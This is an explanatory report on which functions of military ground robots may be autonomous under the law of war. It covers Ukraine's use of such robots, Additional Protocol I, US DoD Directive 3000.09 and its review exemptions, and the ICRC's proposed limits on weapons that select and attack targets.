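# Which functions of military robots may be delegated while people decide on the use of force

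## What military robots do and what the law of war asks of an attack

Military robots are aircraft, boats, submarines and land vehicles that armed forces operate with no one aboard. They carry supplies, watch roads, relay radio signals, clear mines and bring back casualties, and some carry weapons. Armed forces want these robots to do more without an operator steering every movement, but many also hold that people should keep deciding when to use force. Meeting both aims requires dividing a robot's work into functions and deciding which ones it may perform alone. Governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and military lawyers disagree about which functions those are. They argue largely in terms of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

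Fighting is a small part of what land robots do today. In about two years, Ukraine has gone from one-off trials to thousands of uncrewed ground vehicles (land robots, either remotely driven or autonomous), according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. These robots had made more than 100,000 frontline trips by August 20, 2026, Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts August alone above 25,000. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, roughly 95 percent of tasks involve supply or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Another Ukrainian unit, Khartiia, also describes logistics as its robots' main job. These numbers come from Ukrainian units and officials, who have reasons to advertise the programme,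 though they probably have little reason to exaggerate how much water and how many batteries the robots haul.

Nearly all the legal argument concerns the 2 percent. Bidochko writes that in July 2026 a Ukrainian robot boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot carried a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting and engaged targets there. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, that needed no troops nearby. Operators controlling three drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad.

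### One robot and its functions

Suppose a platoon has a tracked robot about the size of a small car. In the morning it takes water, batteries and ammunition to a forward position and brings a wounded soldier back. In the afternoon it stands on a rise and relays radio traffic between squads that cannot reach each other directly. Its target recognition software compares the camera's picture with stored patterns and marks likely people and vehicles. The platoon can also mount a machine gun on it.

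This example robot is made up, but its parts exist on real robots. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics builds a tracked family called THeMIS for transport, surveillance, reconnaissance and combat support, and Ukraine has used the cargo version to evacuate casualties since 2022, according to Santos in *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine*. Rovery, in *THeMIS UGV deployed in 'Spring Storm' with deFNder RWS*, describes an armed THeMIS at a NATO exercise in Estonia, with a 12.7 mm gun and a sight that can detect targets. A company announcement, ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Showcases THeMIS Combat-Cargo UGV at Defense & Security 2025* (2025), presents a version that combines a remote-controlled weapon station with extra cargo space. Ukraine's National Guard has received a larger carrier that hauls 1.5 tons and can evacuate three wounded soldiers at once, as Mukhina (2026)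 reports in *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger*.

The example robot's support functions are these:

- Mobility: driving a route, avoiding obstacles, following a soldier, returning to base.
- Transport: carrying supplies forward and casualties back.
- Relay: passing on radio signals and data.
- Sensing: watching an area, mapping it, noticing movement or gunfire.
- Self-monitoring: checking the battery and detecting faults.

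Its other functions make up the engagement sequence, the steps that lead to a shot:

1. Detecting. The software marks something that stands out from the background, say a warm shape by a tree line.
2. Tracking. It keeps the mark on the same shape while the shape or the robot moves.
3. Identifying. Someone or something works out what the shape is: a person or a truck, and then a soldier or a farmer.
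4. Selecting. This is the step that fixes an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.
5. Prioritising. If there are several targets, one comes first.
6. Approving. The decision that force may be used against this target now.
7. Timing. The choice of moment, for instance after a passer-by has moved on.
8. Firing.

Real systems do not always follow this order, and some rank targets before selecting one. The camera also supports functions on both lists, since it helps the robot avoid ditches and provides the images used for detection. US policy defines autonomous weapons in terms of selecting and engaging targets, and the Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions".

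### Why autonomy belongs to a function

Whether the example robot is autonomous depends on the task. An autonomous function is a task that a machine performs, once started, without further human input, and one robot can have both autonomous and non-autonomous functions. The example robot might follow a soldier up a track by itself while an operator aims the gun by hand.

The standard historical source for this way of thinking is *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017). Drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, they separate three meanings of autonomy: how far a human takes part in the task, how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is, and which task the machine performs. They base their study on the third, and call autonomy as a general attribute of a system "imprecise,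 if not meaningless". A machine that navigates alone raises fewer legal and ethical worries than one that targets alone, and a single label for the whole vehicle does not distinguish between them.

A machine's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it can harm people without an operator's approval. Any autonomous function has to sense, decide and act, but the deciding can be trivial. Boulanin and Verbruggen's example of a simple if–then rule is the landmine, which detonates if the weight on it falls within a set range. No operator approves the explosion. A self-driving cargo carrier needs far more computing and may never harm anyone.

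The two researchers recorded what each of 381 military systems from 12 countries could do by itself, to see where autonomy had spread. Of these systems, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed; for the other 11, this was unclear.

| Area of autonomy | Systems in the 2017 data | Equivalent on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Driving a set route, following a soldier |
| Targeting | at least 154 | Marking, tracking and ranking possible targets |
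| Intelligence | at least 56 | Noticing intruders or gunfire, making maps |
| Interoperability | 55 | Sharing sensor data with other machines |
| Health management | 42 | Detecting faults, recharging |

One system can appear in several rows. Of the 154 systems in the targeting row, 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. In another 50, target recognition helped an operator who kept the decision to engage. For 31 more, the researchers could not establish from open sources whether the system could fire without approval. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, 23 of them certainly unarmed, that passed target information to someone else.

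These counts come from a sample that Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled from open sources. They did not aim for completeness and left out most guided munitions, so the figures do not represent shares of the world's arsenals. The counts also date from April 2017, when most ground robots could navigate alone only in areas mapped beforehand and target recognition dealt mainly with large, distinct objects such as tanks and aircraft. The technology has advanced considerably since then, and the counts are now more outdated than the breakdown by function.

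Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that autonomous functions mostly complemented remote control. Operators handed over the dull or delicate parts of a mission, such as a long transit or a landing on an aircraft carrier, and controlled the rest themselves. Some systems returned to base on their own if the radio link failed. How much of a function people control can therefore change during a single mission.

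### Remote control and the loop

Under remote control, an operator performs the function through the robot, watching its video and choosing each action of its camera, wheels or gun. According to Noone, the operators at Dobropillya worked this way.

With a human "in the loop", the machine does part of the task and then waits for a person's command. On the example robot, the software may find, track and even propose a target, but the gun fires only after a person gives the command.

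With a human "on the loop", the machine acts without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can override it. Many ship and base defences have a mode like this for incoming missiles, when there is too little time for a person to approve each shot.

A fourth label, "out of the loop", covers a machine that selects targets and applies force with no human input or interaction. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the three loop terms to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which applied them to whole weapons. The terms are more informative when applied to individual functions. In a single afternoon, the example robot could drive with a human on the loop, relay radio signals with nobody watching, and fire only with a human in the loop.

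### What counts as an attack

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Many of the Protocol's rules on attacks also bind these states as customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as obligatory.

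Under Article 49, any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even if the side using it is only defending itself. If the example robot's gun returns fire at someone shooting at the casualty it is carrying, that is therefore an attack, and the rules on attacks apply in full. Of the robot's functions, only firing fits the definition directly. Detecting, identifying, selecting and approving are steps that people or machines take toward firing. Hauling water and relaying radio messages are not acts of violence.

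The law still covers support functions. Article 57 begins by requiring constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of "military operations", a wider term than attacks, so the duty applies to a robot driving ammunition through a village. Evacuation also has its own rules. Article 8 limits medical transport status, which brings special protection, to vehicles assigned exclusively to medical work, even if only for a limited period, so a robot that carries ammunition and a wounded soldier on the same trip does not qualify.

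In the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, Christof Heyns, Stuart Casey-Maslen and Thomas Probert propose that, for hospitals and cultural property, "attack" should cover seizure and theft as well as violence. They start from the First Geneva Convention, which forbade attacks on military medical units in 1949, long before Article 49 existed. Under their proposal, soldiers who used the example robot to carry off a hospital's equipment would commit an attack without firing a shot. The proposal leaves the Article 49 definition unchanged for the rules on fighting.

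### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Say the robot's camera marks two people beside a farmhouse. One of them is crouching behind a machine gun.

Under Article 48, the rule of distinction, the parties must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids targeting civilians except while they are taking a direct part in the hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective. If there is doubt about whether the second person at the farmhouse is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 41 forbids attacking the gunner if he clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

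Distinction bears directly on identifying and selecting targets. Software can recognise a tank by its shape, but a person's legal status can depend on what that person is doing, and it can change in a second. The robotic sentry guns in the 2017 data could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Military robots generally could not recognise surrender either, and the one exception Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of was a retired Samsung sentry gun that could detect raised arms.

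Now suppose a family is sheltering in the house. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Some civilian harm can be lawful under this rule, and neither article gives a formula or ratio. Sensors can help estimate the harm by showing who is near the target, but the military advantage depends on what silencing that machine gun would do for the operation. Proportionality affects both approving the attack and timing it, since the family may leave in ten minutes. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that experts were still debating whether anyone could ever put the comparison into an algorithm.

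Alongside both rules, Article 57 requires practical precautions that apply to most of the engagement sequence. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, which involves detecting, tracking and identifying it. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, so the rule covers the choice of the robot's machine gun over another weapon. When selecting and prioritising among objectives that offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and this affects the timing of an attack.

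The last duty to apply is to call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. At the farmhouse, continuing the attack could become unlawful if a child walked into the line of fire after approval. This duty covers tracking, timing and firing, and it implies that someone or something keeps checking after the decision to attack and can stop the gun. The earlier duty to verify applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, but the clause on suspension does not specify who must stop the attack.

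### Review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 applies long before an attack, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure, so each state organises its own review. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats the article as codifying an older customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. If that is right, states outside the Protocol also have a reason to conduct such reviews.

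For the example robot, the review most directly concerns the parts used in the engagement sequence, which are the gun, its mount, and any software that detects, identifies or ranks targets. The unarmed cargo version is much like a truck and raises far fewer legal questions, although "means or method of warfare" is broad enough that one could argue it covers this version too. Once a state proposes to mount the gun, the reviewers have to consider the robot and gun together, including how the recognition software performs in the places where troops expect to use it. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" makes the setting part of the legal question. A robot whose software reliably picks out armoured vehicles in open desert might pass review for use there but not in a market town.

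## The American directive and the operator's choice of targets

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If an operator chooses the targets, a machine may do nearly everything else in an engagement. If the machine chooses them, senior officials normally have to approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The directive bans no type of weapon and binds the whole department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

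The new directive replaced the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the Arms Control Association found "remarkably similar" on a first reading. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it left the approval requirements unchanged, according to Breaking Defense. The new version did add a working group of officials from across the department to advise the people who approve weapons.

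### The case for a flexible standard

Every weapon under the directive must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate", and American officials consider that an advantage. According to a 2018 government white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the right level can differ between weapons, settings and kinds of war, and even between the functions of one weapon.

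On the American view, people who know the weapon and the setting should work out the right level of human involvement for each case. A gun protecting a ship on the open sea from an incoming missile has a few seconds to react, and there are no civilians for miles. If an operator had to approve every shot, the gun would often fire too late. But a rule loose enough for the ship's gun would be reckless for the machine gun on the example robot if it were pointed at a farmhouse with a family inside.

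People can also exercise judgment long before the weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an empty stretch of sea for one hour has made such decisions, even if nobody approves each shot.

Supporters also argue that machines could make attacks more accurate. In a second white paper from 2018, the US government argued that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can help weapons hit military objectives with less risk to civilians. Where that is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The claim is empirical and will be true of only some weapons, which is a reason to test each one. Autonomous weapons might also work where an enemy has cut the radio link, and US officials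 have said that rivals could compel the United States to build them.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the directive is meant to let the department field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. Horowitz later explained in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his team had drafted the text to adapt to new technology. A list of forbidden capabilities would become outdated much faster.

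This is a good argument against one fixed level of control for every weapon, but a weaker one for having no minimum. Without a minimum, outsiders have trouble telling when a weapon has too little human control, and a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that ambiguity benefits the people who deploy these systems. The American case therefore depends heavily on the definitions, tests and reviews that accompany the phrase.

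### What the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It also applies to autonomous functions on armed vehicles that an operator controls from a distance. It does not apply to:

- unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are;
- cyber capabilities;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually;
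- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- any other system that is not a weapon.

Of the directive's exclusions, the one for unarmed platforms matters most for military robots. A cargo robot can choose its own route, follow soldiers and return to base without approval under the directive, though other safety rules and the law-of-war duty of constant care for civilians still apply. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. The exclusion makes sense because an unarmed robot cannot directly cause such an engagement.

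It might do so indirectly. Suppose the example robot carries no gun but marks a vehicle as hostile and sends the location to an armed drone. The robot is an unarmed platform, yet its software has helped to find the target. The Department of Defense takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary, and the directive has no rule for a spotter and a shooter on different machines. It would be sensible to assess the drone together with the data it relies on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises the broader problem that, if weapons become parts of a connected network, definitions applied to one weapon at a time may miss where the autonomy is.

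### Three categories of weapon

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition. It finds and attacks enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing a particular one.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still a kind of autonomous weapon.

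A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Here the machine may still perform a long list of functions:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets;
- cueing them, which means drawing the operator's attention to them;
- prioritising the targets that the operator has selected;
- timing the shot;
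- terminal guidance, the steering that brings a munition onto its target at the end of its flight.

The list is open-ended, but the operator must keep control of the decision to select targets for engagement. Of the eight steps in the engagement sequence, from detecting to firing, the directive therefore reserves only selecting for a person. It does not mention the separate step of approving. It defines target selection as identifying targets "for engagement", so it treats choosing a target and deciding to attack it as one act.

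An operator could select a truck at noon and let the robot fire ten minutes later, when it has a clear shot, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. In those ten minutes a family might walk up to the truck, and the duty to suspend an attack that has become unlawful would apply. The directive has two relevant safeguards, though neither requires anyone to check the truck again just before the shot. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise must stop or get more input. People who use them must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force.

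An operator's control over a semi-autonomous weapon can be quite indirect. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous. The seeker, the sensor that finds the target, switches on in flight, and the missile homes in on what it detects. Crews use tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. If they misjudge, the missile may hit something nobody selected, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on intended use.

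Intended use also matters when a weapon can do more than its users allow. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Used that way, the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though its technology could support a different classification. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Commanders may not modify a weapon or use it outside the exemptions without specific approval.

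### How specific a target group must be

An operator may select a specific target group instead of picking out each target individually. The Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank.

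With the example robot, an operator could select the four trucks parked at a crossroads and let the gun engage them in whatever order works best. If the operator instead told the robot to fire at any military truck it met on the road, the robot would be choosing the individual trucks, which would make it an autonomous weapon even if its software recognised trucks perfectly.

What counts as a specific target group is clear in extreme cases but not in intermediate ones, because the directive sets no maximum size for a group, no limit on the area it may occupy and no time after which a selection expires. This gap is serious because the definition of a group determines how much searching a robot may do under one human choice. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly bounded a group must be, citing the example of a tank formation that scatters after an operator has selected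 it.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review is reviewed twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, which does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

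At the first review, the officials mainly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon would allow appropriate human judgment, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that it would end an engagement or seek operator input if it could not stay within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for a demonstration that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. By then there must be adequate training, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, a full legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

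Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defence against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. They must protect installations with people in them or vehicles with people aboard.
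3. Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for instance by jamming a drone's electronics.

These weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. The department must also document why an exemption applies.

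The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review provisions, so a weapon must still meet the general standard of human judgment, the separate testing requirements and the law of war. However, it can enter service without senior officials checking that it meets them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this process works. A spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. By 2023 the Pentagon was declining to comment on reviews of particular weapons, DefenseScoop reported. There is thus no public case in which the reviewers approved or rejected a weapon and explained why.

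More public evidence exists about the offices behind the process, and it is discouraging. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These findings concern military AI in general, so they do not show that anyone reviewed a weapon badly. But supporters defend flexibility by arguing that careful institutions will apply it, and this office was short of staff.

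### The example robot in four configurations

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first step is to determine whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. The next steps cover the other three exemptions in turn. A weapon that meets none of these conditions goes to the senior officials.

The unarmed robot hauls water, relays radio traffic and watches a road. The chart covers only weapons, so it does not apply to this robot, even though the robot has target recognition software. Whether the chart applies to a robot that spots targets for another weapon remains an open question.

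In the armed case, the platoon mounts a machine gun on the robot and the operator selects the targets. The robot drives itself to a rise, finds and tracks two people beside the farmhouse, and alerts the operator, who selects the one behind a machine gun there. The robot may then time the shot. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, which the first question on the chart exempts from senior review. Under American policy, it can lawfully kill people without any senior review of its design, provided it has passed the ordinary tests and legal review.

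**Armed and supervised, in defence against materiel.** The robot now fires at incoming attack drones without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Whether it needs senior review depends on what it protects:

- If it guards a base with people in it, or a crewed vehicle, against drones that arrive quickly or in large numbers, it is exempt.
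- If it defends itself or other deployed robots, it is also exempt, and this exemption does not mention fast or massed attacks.
- If it protects a squad walking across a field, the position is less clear. Soldiers on foot are neither an installation nor a vehicle, so on a plain reading the robot would need review.

It is also unclear whether "materiel" includes crewed equipment. An attack drone is plainly equipment, but so is a truck with a driver inside, and the exemptions do not explicitly require the equipment to be uncrewed.

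An armed robot designed to guard a track at night and fire at anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review. No exemption applies, because the exemptions for weapons that select their own targets cover only materiel. Adding a supervising operator with a stop button would not change this. The officials could approve the robot, since the directive does not forbid machines from selecting people as targets.

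| Configuration | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed, operator selects targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed, supervised, engages incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it protects an occupied installation, a crewed vehicle or robots |
| Armed, selects people | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

A robot that found and attacked enemy trucks by itself would also need both reviews, because it would not be acting in defence. The American requirement for review therefore depends on the purpose of the shooting as well as on who chooses the target.

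### No ban and no required human in the loop

The directive allows robots to use lethal force and does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. The semi-autonomous configuration above needs no special permission to use lethal force, and the directive sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

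The mistake is also common inside the Pentagon, as Lawfare has noted. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which needs no further intervention after someone activates it. The official may have been describing American practice. If every weapon in service either engages targets that an operator has selected or fits one of the defensive exemptions, someone who had worked with these weapons for years could reasonably mistake the practice for a rule.

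More careful sources also make small mistakes. The Congressional Research Service correctly writes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but its primer loosely describes the senior review as applying to semi-autonomous weapons too. Just Security suggests that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the directive creates a procedure for authorising them and does not report whether anyone has used it.

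An engineer who wrongly believes the directive bans autonomous weapons may drop a design that the reviewers would have approved, and a member of Congress who wrongly believes it requires a human in the loop may see no need to pass a law requiring one.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also called for a review of the directive every year after that. The new text must fit the memorandum's general policy on AI, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", adapting commercial and open-source AI, and testing. Under that policy, commanders remain accountable for meeting certain legal obligations.

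The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when needed. This is its nearest equivalent to "human judgment", a phrase it does not use. A person could monitor and correct a system without choosing any targets. However, the definition applies to AI across national security, and a weapons directive could easily keep a stricter standard.

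Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the haste. In a letter of June 12 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An ally might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego asked how the update would prevent this and requested answers by June 26. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write into law that people have the central role in decisions on force.

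Gallego's point about allies is strong because it holds even for someone who cares only about American military power. When he wrote, it was not known whether the update would weaken testing. Searches on December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon might have finished an update without publishing it, but it could not lawfully have kept the change from Congress for long. Critics are right that the executive branch can rewrite the directive without congressional approval, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, with reasons, and a later law requires notice of any waiver.

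The forces that would use such weapons are already expanding. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027.

Some senators want parts of the directive in statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and also sets conditions. Systems would have to:

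- allow operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene in or terminate their operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It keeps the term "appropriate levels of human judgment", which still has no full definition.

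If the final law applied the conditions on supervision and termination to every autonomous weapon, it would go further than the directive. The directive allows a weapon that nobody can call back after activation if the senior officials approve it, but such a weapon would be hard to justify under the committee's conditions. The record-keeping rule would help investigators reconstruct why a machine chose a target. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and that year's budget request would have cut the office's funding by two thirds.

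The directive's limits also figured in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

### The reported change in targeting doctrine

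A second change may already have happened in joint targeting doctrine, the guidance the American services share on choosing and attacking targets. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a new version in April. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises the report and writes that the revision opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

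Two sources word the key phrase differently. Sputnik's Chinese-language article *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions "under human control". It adds that people initiate actions under the current rules, and that the speed of future war and rivals' progress could require fully autonomous systems. Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026) has "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The difference may come from translation, since the Russian word *kontrol* can mean checking as well as control. Sputnik is Russian state media and Wondrasek writes for a software company's blog, so neither source is firm evidence of the exact wording.

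An operator who controls an attack might have to choose the target, while one who monitors it might only be able to stop it. If "monitoring" is the right word, the doctrine describes something close to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive allows such weapons, but they need senior approval unless a defensive exemption applies. The directive also requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write joint doctrine consistent with it. The new doctrine can therefore prepare commanders for weapons that start attacks themselves, but under the 2023 rules it cannot authorise those weapons.

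## The Red Cross and treaty case for limits on machines that select and attack

Under the American directive, senior officials may approve a robot that selects and shoots people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that helps develop and promote the law of war, wants a treaty that bans such robots. It also wants binding limits on every other weapon that chooses its own targets. The ICRC first recommended these rules in May 2021, according to the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. The fullest current version is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued with light edits that December.

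The proposal concerns the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon much as the American directive does, but it also includes crude weapons such as landmines, which the directive leaves out.

### From people's duties to limits on weapons

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can follow the law only through the decisions of people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, though it accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks in the process.

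Once activated, a weapon that selects and attacks targets applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, a general description such as the heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object and probably does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. An operator who aims the example robot's gun at a farmhouse can look at the farmhouse first, but one who tells the robot to fire at anything shaped like an armoured vehicle for the next six hours has to judge vehicles that have not arrived yet.

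The ICRC concludes from this that, when activating the weapon, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a family driving down the road in the fourth hour. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that began at activation. It compares this with a 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules usually applied to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine.

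The ICRC argues that users can meet their duties only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small, because nobody can assess an unlimited number of possible strikes. A user could assess the few strikes possible when a weapon operates for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but a weapon operating overnight in a town leaves far too many to consider.

### Functions outside the proposed rules

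This reasoning explains why the ICRC does not propose limits on a robot's driving. If the example robot chooses its own route to a forward position, its user may not know which track it will take, but this does not make the user less certain about who will be shot. The ICRC expressly excludes from its proposed limits weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation or locking on to targets defined beforehand. Transport and surveillance are also excluded because neither applies force.

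The ICRC also excludes software that helps people decide on targets, which it has addressed in a separate submission to the United Nations. If the example robot marks a vehicle and an operator then decides to fire, the proposed treaty would not cover the marking. A robot with the same camera and recognition software would come under the treaty if its gun could fire on a match without a person's approval.

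### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The first proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon behaves after activation, and about swarms whose joint behaviour emerges only in use. It compares using such weapons to firing blind. Existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so much of this ban would make an existing rule explicit.

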